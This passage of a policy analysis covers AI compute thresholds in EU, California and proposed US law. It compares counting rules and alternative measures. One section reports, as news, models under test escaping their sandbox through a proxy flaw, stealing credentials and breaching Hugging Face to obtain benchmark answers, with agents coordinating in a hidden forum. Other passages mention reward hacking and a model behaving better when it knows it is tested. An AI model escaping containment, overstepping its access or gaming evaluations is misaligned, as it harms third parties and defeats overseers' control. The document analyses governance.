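| Better recipes, confidence interval (Ho and colleagues) | 1.8 to 5.3 times a year | 6 to 147 times | No |
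| Better recipes, large scale (Gundlach and colleagues) | 2.2 times a year | 11 times | No |
| Better recipes, small scale (Gundlach and colleagues) | Under 1.5 times a year | Under 3.5 times | No |

At the central rate, six weeks of progress in training methods saves as many operations as one level of Strassen's method. Six months of progress saves as many as Winograd filtering realistically can, at best, in most image networks.

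EU negotiators agreed on the 10^25 threshold in December 2023. If the central rate has held since then, a developer can now match a 10^25 FLOP model from that time with about 4.4 × 10^23 FLOP. The confidence interval gives a range of 7 × 10^22 to 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, all well below the threshold.

Ho and colleagues also found evidence in favour of thresholds. They attributed 60% to 95% of the improvement in language models to larger scale and the rest to better algorithms, because developers increased compute even faster than they reduced the amount needed for a given capability. Compute therefore remains a useful guide to capability among models of the same age, but it is a poor guide for comparing new models with old ones, as a fixed threshold does.

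### Where the gains come from

*On the origin of algorithmic progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) questions how widely the historical rate applies. It starts from an estimate, based on the work of Ho and colleagues, that efficiency improved 22,000 times between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed important innovations from small models one at a time and measured how much more compute the models needed. Together, these innovations explained a gain of less than 10 times. Including other improvements reported in the literature brought the total to less than 100 times.

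Much of the missing gain depended on scale. When Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs (an older design that reads text one token at a time) at several sizes, the transformer's advantage grew with the amount of compute. Hypothetically, if the two started out equal and the LSTM needed 26% more operations relative to the transformer each time both grew tenfold, it would need 1.26 times as many after one tenfold increase and about ten times as many after ten. By extrapolating their results to large models, they could account for a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from the switch to transformers.

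This is partly reassuring for regulators. Small developers have gained less from better methods than the eight-month figure implies, so models far below a threshold may be catching up at a slower rate. But the models closest to a threshold gain the most. And if one change of architecture produced most of the historical gain, the average rate is a poor guide to the next few years, because another such change could quickly make a threshold outdated.

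Recent evidence points to faster progress. In November 2026, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a record of how well its base models predict the company's code. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, used these data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) to calculate that loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown, because each further reduction in loss takes more compute than the last.

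More compute alone is therefore an unlikely explanation. The loss curve combines the effects of more compute, better algorithms and better data, so it doesn't show that training has become seven times more efficient. Training data that resembles OpenAI's code more closely would also improve the score. The result covers one company and one kind of text, but it gives regulators little reason to expect the historical rate of 2.8 times a year to be an upper limit.

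### Capability added outside the main run

All these estimates concern pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, but developers can improve a finished model much more cheaply. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) surveys techniques such as teaching a model to use tools and prompting it to work step by step. Most improved test results by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some by more than a twentyfold increase would have. The additional training typically cost less than 1% of the original run. These gains apply to particular tasks, so one can't multiply them together to get a general improvement.

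Reasoning at run time moves computation from training to use, where a training threshold doesn't count it. A model that writes out a long chain of thought before answering uses more operations for each answer. Jones (2021) measured the trade-off between training and run-time computation in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, using programs that play the game Hex. A program with a tenth of the training could play equally well if it used about fifteen times as much computation during play. The exact ratio may not apply to language models, and extra computation at run time can't supply knowledge that a model never learned. But a user with plenty of chips can get better performance from a model than its training compute suggests.

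Distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs, is harder still for a threshold to deal with. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its reasoning model R1, to train several smaller models. One of these, with about 7 billion parameters, scored 55.5% on a demanding American mathematics competition, while OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o scored 9.3%. The approximate counts are:

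```
Base model of the student:      6 × (7.6 × 10^9) × (18 × 10^12)    =  8 × 10^23 FLOP
Generating the examples:        2 × (37 × 10^9) × (8 × 10^9)       =  6 × 10^20 FLOP
Training on them twice:         6 × (7.6 × 10^9) × (16 × 10^9)     =  7 × 10^20 FLOP
```

The last two lines assume an average of 10,000 tokens per example. Even if the average were several times higher, the synthetic data and additional training would add less than 1% to the student's total. The European Commission lets developers leave out the teacher model's training compute, but including it would not have changed the result much in this case. R1's base model took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so both teacher and student were below the EU's 10^25 threshold.

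A mathematics score does not measure danger, and the student was much weaker than its teacher on broader tasks. Distillation also requires someone to train a strong teacher first, so it is more of a problem for containing a capability after it appears than for identifying the first model that has it.

### Hooker's critique and the filter defence

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab Cohere For AI, collected many of these objections in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Hooker concluded that thresholds as then implemented were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that researchers are poor at predicting which abilities will appear at which scale.

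Newer, smaller models often outperform older, larger ones. Falcon 180B, released in 2023, has 180 billion parameters and was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, using about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Llama 3 8B, released the next year, outperformed it on common tests after using about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a fifth as much. Falcon would have the higher compute count whether nominal or executed operations were counted, even though Llama performed better.

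Heim and Koessler answer this sort of criticism by saying that a threshold only filters models for later tests, so it need not rank them correctly. This answer works for models above the threshold. If a regulator inspects a weak model, the developer loses some time and money, and the inspection shows that the model is weak.

The answer is less convincing for models below the threshold. Nobody is obliged to inspect them, so later tests can't catch a dangerous model that used too little compute. A filter with this weakness is acceptable only while the most dangerous models are also among the largest. Hooker doubts that this will last, and Heim and Koessler's description of compute as a crude proxy leaves open when it will stop being true. They disagree more about how often regulators will update the threshold, and what else regulators will use to identify models, than about whether compute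 is imperfect.

### Models below the American threshold

When President Biden's executive order introduced the threshold of 10^26 operations in October 2023, it exceeded the training compute of every publicly known model. In December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models released that year used fewer than 10^26 operations.

California's lawmakers had prepared mainly for the opposite problem, "scope creep". Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that cheaper computing and heavy investment could push more models across the threshold and bring more developers under the law. The annual review in SB 53 is partly a response to this. McCandlish's figures suggest that improvements in training can also leave models from the best-known developers outside the definition.

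The legal consequences are limited. Under SB 53, one model above 10^26 operations makes a company a frontier developer. But the duty to publish a transparency report at release applies only to models above the threshold, and the definition of a reportable incident also refers to frontier models. A company could therefore be covered while most of its products are not. Anthropic publishes safety documents for its models anyway, so the gap matters most for companies less willing to do so, because it limits what the state could require from them.

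Fast arithmetic can hardly explain a gap like this. If developers used one level of Strassen's method throughout, counting nominal instead of executed operations would push only models with an executed count between about 8.8 × 10^25 and 10^26 over the threshold. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would stay below it either way. The other counting rules could matter more. Orrick notes that California's total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer who counted only the first training run could miss a large share of it.

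### An incident that the law did not cover

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing two advanced models on a cybersecurity benchmark with their usual safety restrictions reduced or switched off. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, the models found a previously unknown flaw in the proxy connecting their isolated test environment to the internet and escaped through it. They inferred that Hugging Face might store the benchmark's answers, obtained credentials and broke into parts of the company's production systems. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 1,200 AI agents found a hidden message board where they could coordinate, and that 700 joined the attack.

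OpenAI did not have to report the incident to the state under SB 53. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said it "did not meet the threshold". The word is misleading because here it refers to the kind of incident, not an amount of compute. As Mission Local explains, the law requires reports only for a short list of events that occur outside an evaluation, such as injury, death or dangerously deceptive behaviour by a model. A spokesperson for the office added that the law was never meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

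McCandlish also refers to the compute threshold in discussing the case, but the state's explanation doesn't depend on it. The same attack by a model trained with 10^27 operations would also not have been reportable if it caused none of the listed harms. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that the incident would have been covered by SB 1047, an earlier bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. That bill also applied to models above 10^26 operations, with a minimum training cost of $100 million, so any difference in coverage would have come from the duties it imposed and not from a better measure of compute.

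The case is therefore weak evidence against compute thresholds, though it shows that a threshold can work as intended and still achieve little if the duties it triggers are too narrow. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but has since asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

### California's review

Changing the 10^26 figure requires a new law. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition, but legislators removed that power, according to a 2025 California Assembly committee analysis. The state's Department of Technology can only recommend changes. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), an expert report Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047, had already advised against relying on compute alone.

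On 18 November 2026, the state released a report on strengthening its AI laws. Its recommendations, as summarised in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), go well beyond transparency:

- The state would set baseline safety standards for all AI companies, with independent testing during training, development and deployment.
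- Companies would have to report more kinds of incidents and prepare verified ways to shut down their models. In an emergency, the state could order a shutdown.
- The state could limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor.

Broader incident reporting is the most direct response to the Hugging Face case. Standards for all companies would also make the 10^26 threshold less important, since models below it would no longer be exempt from every duty. But independent testing at each stage is expensive, so if California adopts the proposal, it will probably still need a rule for deciding which models get the most thorough tests, and compute is one possible basis. The legislature would have to turn most of these recommendations into law.

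### The dispute over 10^25

In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) proposes a lower compute threshold for a federal law, together with a test of the developer's size. A developer would be covered only if it met both conditions:

1. It develops models that require more than 10^25 training FLOP.
2. It earns more than $500 million a year from AI, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

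Covered developers would have to test for catastrophic risks, publish risk reports at least every six months and hire independent evaluators. Anthropic acknowledges that the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall, and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may make sense later.

A draft bill based on these ideas leaked in October. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, called it "a translation of those ideas into legislative language" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, 2026). David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, objected to the threshold. He asked whether 10^25 was still the frontier and warned that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

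Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he argued that leading models use about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold, so the rules would reach developers of much less capable systems. Rich companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance more easily than small ones, so the law could protect companies like Anthropic from competition.

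That would be a serious problem for a rule based on 10^25 FLOP alone, like the EU's, but much less of one for Anthropic's published framework. A startup with $20 million in AI revenue and $50 million in research spending would be exempt however much compute it used. If it trained a model above 10^26 FLOP, it would have fewer obligations than under the current state laws. For Sacks's objection to apply to startups, the bill would have to weaken or drop the second condition.

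The word "eventually" makes the argument more plausible. As operations get cheaper, nearly any large software company could afford a 10^25 FLOP model within a few years, so the compute condition would exclude few of them. The $500 million figure rises with inflation but not with the growth of the AI industry, so more companies would meet that condition too. But they would be medium-sized or large businesses, hardly the small developers that Sacks describes.

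McCandlish's statement also makes it harder to define a frontier model by a threshold of 10^27 FLOP. If most of a leading company's models use less than a tenth of that much compute, a threshold near 10^27 would exclude nearly all of them. Sacks is right that a 10^25 threshold would cover many models far from the most capable. But raising it to match the largest training runs would exclude many strong models trained more efficiently.

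Lowering the American threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP would also offset roughly two years of progress in training methods. Ho and colleagues estimate that such progress cuts the compute needed for a given capability tenfold in about 27 months, with a confidence interval of 17 to 47 months. One level of Strassen's method would cancel about six weeks of those two years, and only if the law counted executed operations.

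## Counting rules and other measures that could hold

Lawmakers could protect a compute threshold from faster algorithms and new hardware by defining the count more exactly, or they could replace it with another measure. A good measure should give the same result when a developer runs the same calculation with a faster algorithm or on a different kind of chip. Outsiders should also be able to check it. The main candidates compare as follows:

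| Measure | Same under a faster algorithm? | Same on new hardware? | What an outsider needs to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executed count | No | Unclear for analogue chips | Records of every routine the chips ran |
| Nominal count | Yes, for standard layers | Yes | The network's design and the amount of data |
| Weighted chip-hours | No | Only if the weights are right | Usage logs or cloud records |
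| Cost of a training run | No | No | Accounts for that run |
| Company revenue or spending | Mostly | Mostly | Audited accounts |
| Effective compute | Yes, if based on the nominal count | Yes | The training method and comparison runs |
| Capability tests | Yes | Yes | Access to the finished model |
| Perplexity | Yes | Yes | Access to the model before its later training |

### A nominal-count rule

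None of the four laws contains a nominal-count rule, but a short one could read:

1. For each layer, count the additions and multiplications in its standard formula, with two operations for each multiply-accumulate.
2. Add up these counts for every forward and backward pass, in every stage of training that the law covers.
3. Ignore the algorithm, the number format and the type of hardware. Leave out recomputed values and passes repeated to reduce noise.
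4. If a layer has no standard formula on the regulator's list, count the operations executed and document them.

The convolution layer with 64 input and 64 output pictures of 56 by 56 pixels takes 231 million FLOP per image in the forward pass, or about 694 million with both gradients. Winograd's method with the smallest tile would reduce the executed count to roughly 320 million. Under this rule, the developer reports 694 million whether or not it uses Winograd's method.

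For example, a photonic processor with a 128-by-128 grid has to split a 4,096-by-4,096 weight matrix into 1,024 blocks, each of which takes 32,768 operations per token. The total is 34 million, the same as on a GPU. If the processor averages the results of four passes to reduce noise, it performs 134 million multiplications and additions, but the count stays at 34 million.

### Layers without a clear standard form

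The rule becomes harder to apply if a developer trains the transformed filter directly. F(2,3) turns a filter of three weights into four numbers, and in the earlier example (2, 1, 3) became (2, 3, 2, 3). Training normally adjusts the three weights, but it could adjust the four numbers instead. If it changes the last one to 4, multiplying out the algorithm shows that the first output still uses the filter (2, 1, 3), while its neighbour now uses (1, 1, 4). An ordinary convolution cannot do this because it applies the same filter everywhere.

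The 56-by-56 layer would then have two plausible nominal counts. Writing each output as a weighted sum of nine pixels per channel gives 231 million FLOP, and following the layer's own definition gives about 106 million. The lower count is hard to defend because the new layer can do everything an ordinary convolution can and more.

The rule needs a list of layer types with a formula for each, because counting every layer as a single full matrix can overstate the computation. Some networks deliberately squeeze 4,096 numbers down to 64 and expand them again, which takes about 1 million FLOP. A single full matrix would take 34 million for the same step, though it would also be more flexible.

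That list should also cover attention. A language model uses only the scores between a token and earlier tokens, which are about half of all pairs. Some programs calculate every score and discard half, while others skip the unused ones. In the GPT-3-sized layer described earlier, counting only the scores the model uses lowers the total by 5% at 8,192 tokens and by 32% at 131,072. For long texts, this choice changes the total more than one level of Strassen's method does.

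A few experimental language models have layers with convolution filters as long as the text itself. At 8,192 tokens, direct convolution, the textbook method, takes more than 50 times as many operations as the FFT by a rough count, and no developer would use it. A nominal count based on it would greatly overstate the training compute, so the list should give the FFT formula for these layers.

Some networks repeat a calculation until the result settles, so the length of the calculation isn't fixed. Microsoft's analogue optical computer takes about nine loops to settle, but a digital program might reach the same answer in more or fewer. For these networks, the regulator would have to accept a documented count of the steps taken.

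### Checking a nominal count

Developers keep their network designs and training data secret, so an outsider usually cannot recalculate the nominal count. Chip time allows a rough check, because the reported count divided by the number of operations the chips could have performed at full speed should be a believable utilisation. A figure like Lavin and Gray's 135% would mean that the developer used a fast algorithm or that someone made a mistake. An unusually low figure could mean that the developer underreported. An auditor with confidential access to the design could then determine the cause.

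Heim and Koessler think the exact counting method is not critical, because the compute used in the largest runs has grown about fourfold a year. At that rate, about five weeks of growth offsets the reduction from one level of Strassen's method. This is a good reason not to worry much about the threshold's exact position, but the counting method still matters to a company whose model is above the threshold by one count and below it by the other.

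### Export controls

US export controls offer a model for part of the definition. The Export Administration Regulations give each AI chip a score called total processing performance:

```
score = 2 × (trillion multiply-accumulates per second) × (bits per number)
```

An H100 performs 989 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits, so it scores about 15,800, well above the main limit of 4,800 that the Commerce Department set in 2023. At eight bits it runs twice as fast but gets the same score. The regulations specify that a multiply-accumulate counts as two operations and that chips get no credit for skipping multiplications by zero, while the training thresholds lack definitions this precise.

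Counting each operation in proportion to its bit length is less suitable for a training threshold, because a developer could halve a model's total by training with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, even if the model turned out equally capable. For analogue chips, it is also unclear which bit length to use. The fastest version of Zhou and colleagues' photonic chip would score 36,000 at its stated six bits, but 24,000 if a stricter definition made that four bits.

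The AI diffusion rule of January 2025 came closer to a training threshold, because it restricted exports of the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. In May 2025, before most of the rule applied, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind it, so any counting instructions in it have no legal force today.

### Weighted chip-hours

Chip time is easier to check than operations. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that AI companies log the chip type and chip-hours of every workload and convert the hours to a common unit such as H100-equivalents. They aim to verify a deliberate slowdown by tracking the share of a company's computing that goes into making AI more capable. In their examples, that share falls from 66% to 20%. Companies would publish the figures and the conversion ratios, perhaps every two weeks, and a third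 party would audit them.

Dean and Larsen acknowledge that companies determined to evade their basic method could do so. They think further auditing measures could keep the error at around 6% even with such companies.

Weighted chip-hours would fail the algorithm test as a threshold for a single model. In the earlier image-generator example, Winograd's method cut chip time from 200,000 hours to about 133,000 without changing the model. A company-wide measure avoids most of this problem, because a company that finishes one run sooner will generally use the chips for something else.

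The conversion ratios are the weak point for new hardware. Suppose a company spends a million H100-hours on research and a million hours of a new photonic chip on serving customers. If an hour on the new chip counts as one H100-hour, research is 50% of the total. If it counts as three, research is 25%, so the company has a reason to argue for the higher ratio.

Peak speed alone is a poor basis for the ratio. According to *The Case for More Fine Grained Tracking of Compute for AI*, comparing the FLOP/s of chips with different architectures means comparing different units of work. Memory speed is also a problem because the usual figure describes memory outside the processor, while companies such as Groq and Cerebras build memory into the processor. A better ratio might come from timing the same training task on each chip, although the result would depend on the task.

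Converting conventional chips to a common unit is workable. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* combines chips from NVIDIA, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei into a worldwide total of more than 15 million H100-equivalents.

Company-wide measures may also become more useful as individual training runs become a worse guide to whether a developer is at the frontier. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks a developer could in future stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26 FLOP. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning use so much of it. A threshold for single runs would miss most of that compute.

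Smaller runs would also be harder to monitor. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user backslashN notes that Anthropic's recent statement about models below 10^26 FLOP includes reinforcement learning, and worries that agreements based on watching large clusters could soon miss dangerous training. A commenter points out in reply that the statement covers "most" of the year's models, so the largest may still exceed that figure.

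### Revenue and spending

Revenue and total spending pass all three tests reasonably well because they don't depend on how the training computation is done. They are also the easiest figures to audit. But they give no information about a particular model. A new laboratory with little revenue could train a dangerous model, which is why Anthropic's proposed framework also counts research spending.

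The cost of a single training run is a worse measure. New York's original law applied only above a compute cost of $100 million. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 price, that sum would buy about 1.4 × 10^26 operations. If operations per dollar keep doubling every 2.1 years, it will buy about 10^27 by 2030. A fixed cost threshold therefore exempts larger models over time, and cheap photonic training would speed this up.

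The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* notes that the amendments that dropped New York's cost floor also removed a provision on distilled models that had addressed a weakness of compute thresholds.

### Effective compute

Effective compute adjusts the operation count for better training methods by counting the operations an older reference method would need to produce an equally good model. If the reference is a typical method from December 2023 and progress has continued at Ho and colleagues' central rate, a model trained today with 10^25 FLOP has an effective compute of about 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP.

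In principle this corrects for the largest known error in compute thresholds, but the correction is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the same model runs from about 6 × 10^25 to 1.5 × 10^27, so the model might fall on either side of a 10^26 threshold. An average rate is also a poor measure of one developer's methods. Measuring those directly would require training comparison models with both the old and new methods, and Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that the answer would change with model size.

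The adjustment also has to exclude savings from faster arithmetic. If a developer reports a nominal count and the regulator adds a bonus for using Strassen's method, the same saving is counted twice.

Heim and Koessler agree that effective compute tracks risk better than plain compute but consider it much harder to measure. For now it seems more useful for deciding how far to move a threshold than for classifying individual models.

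### Capability tests

Capability tests measure the finished model, so it makes no difference how the chips did the arithmetic. They would also show whether analogue noise had made a model weaker. Their main disadvantage is that testers cannot begin until there is a model to test, which is too late for a first filter.

A regulator also needs to choose the tests. An index such as the Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score, which is convenient for a threshold, but scores depend on how the testers run the model. Anthropic compared its models with OpenAI's on an internal version of the index, using the best internal settings for Claude and public settings for OpenAI's models. 机器之心 points out that the scores are therefore not strictly comparable. A law would have to specify the tools, the instructions and how much computation the model may use for each answer.

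Measuring a model's general ability is also not the same as measuring its danger. The Center for Data Innovation says the current thresholds have no strong technical basis. It wants Congress to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, to write a definition based on capabilities relevant to the risks in question and to update it regularly. A House draft bill, the Great American AI Act, would nonetheless copy the 10^26 figure into federal law.

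### Perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that AI developers should compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards. Perplexity is available earlier than a capability test.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next token a probability of one quarter every time, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. Better predictions give lower perplexity. Pre-training loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so each can be calculated from the other.

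*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a proposal in which each company would commit not to pass certain limits until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026) reports that these limits would be based only partly on perplexity. A week later, in *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI called more broadly for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

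Perplexity passes the algorithm and hardware tests, because the same weights make the same predictions. Unlike an operation count, perplexity also reflects better data and training methods.

Outsiders would find a model's loss harder to check or compare, partly because models split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models both give a word a probability of one quarter. One treats the word as a single token and has a perplexity of 4. The other splits it into two tokens, gives each a probability of one half, and has a perplexity of 2. Measuring the loss per character instead of per token removes this discrepancy.

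Using a common test text does not remove the effect of the training data. A model trained mostly on computer code will predict code well, whatever its other abilities. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) found that the training data and the tokenizer, the program that splits the text, determine how a loss on one kind of text relates to losses on other texts and tasks. A common test text might therefore rank two companies' models wrongly. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that OpenAI and Anthropic currently each measure loss on their own data in their own units, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable.

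### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan answered Pachocki on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own loss figures and three objections to using loss as a limit. The most serious is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards to solve problems and act as an assistant. 机器之心 gives these figures from Kaplan's post:

| Model | Pre-training loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
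|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, similarly points out that OpenAI's curve shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart.

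Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily make their loss look worse. They normally shrink the adjustments to the weights towards the end of training, and changing that schedule can raise the measured loss without harming the finished product. They could also train with an objective other than predicting the next token. Customers don't choose a model for its low loss, so a developer would give up almost nothing by raising it. To score badly on a capability index, a company would have to sell a worse product or cheat on the test. It could, for example, test its model with poor instructions, but an auditor with access to the model could repeat the test.

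The third objection is that a limit on pre-training would push companies towards smaller base models with much heavier reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers less safe. A badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores instead of doing the task. Anthropic compared four models that went through the same later training, and the misbehaviour score fell from 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, because Fable also showed the most awareness of being tested and may have behaved better for that reason. More pre-training also carries a risk, because models with lower loss can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor.

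The first objection is enough to rule out loss as the only limit. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, but the objection rests largely on OpenAI's own loss figures. Loss could still serve as an early warning, because a very low loss is good evidence that a model is capable. A high loss is weak evidence that a model isn't capable, and so is low training compute, but the EU and American compute totals at least include reinforcement learning.

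### Combining measures

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent evaluators working inside the companies would check the results, including those for unreleased models. Heim and Koessler suggest simpler combinations, pairing compute with capability tests to find the most capable models and with user numbers to find the most widely used.

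A law's coverage depends as much on how it combines its conditions as on which conditions it uses. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP might match the best models on capability tests. A law that requires both 10^26 FLOP and a high score would miss it, while a law that requires either one would cover it. Requiring every condition spares small companies and weak models, but a fault in any one measure can let a dangerous model through. Requiring only one condition makes such a miss less likely, but a fault in any one measure can then bring small companies and weak models under the law.

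The EU's rule is closer to an "or" test, since the European Commission can also use other grounds to classify a model that is below the compute threshold. Anthropic's proposed federal framework uses an "and" test, so it would not cover a company whose models all stayed below 10^25 FLOP, however capable those models were.

A sensible arrangement would use the measures in the order they become available. Developers would have to notify the regulator before training a model whose nominal count exceeded a fairly low threshold. Capability tests would then determine which safety duties apply, and company size could determine how much paperwork those duties involve. The regulator would also need the power to order tests of models below the threshold when other evidence gave cause for concern.

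### Revising the threshold

Even with a well-defined counting rule, someone has to set the threshold's value, and there are reasons both to lower it and to raise it over time. At Ho and colleagues' central rate of algorithmic progress, a 10^25 threshold would have to fall to about 3.5 × 10^24 after one year and 4.4 × 10^23 after three to stay at the same level of capability. To keep up with the largest training runs if they grow fourfold a year, it would have to rise to 4 × 10^25 after one year and 6.4 × 10^26 after three. An automatic formula therefore can't replace a decision about what the threshold is for.

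Heim and Koessler list other reasons to change the threshold. Regulators might raise it if they learned that models near it pose little risk, or if society became better at coping with attacks and failures. They might lower it if malicious users became more numerous or more capable.

The EU can act faster than California. Article 51(3) lets the European Commission change the thresholds and supplement the benchmarks and indicators through a delegated act. Such an act takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within a set period. California's yearly review can lead only to a recommendation to the legislature. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement SB 53, lists the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape California's approach for years.

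A regulator that can change the threshold quickly can also weaken it quickly under industry pressure, and frequent changes make it harder for developers to plan a training run that takes months. Reviewing the threshold on a fixed date and publishing the reasons for each decision would limit both problems.

Regulators could adopt a nominal-count rule without waiting for a new threshold. The Commission could add it to the annex of its guidelines, which already excludes recomputation, without amending the AI Act. California's Department of Technology could recommend the same definition in its first review, due by 1 January 2027.
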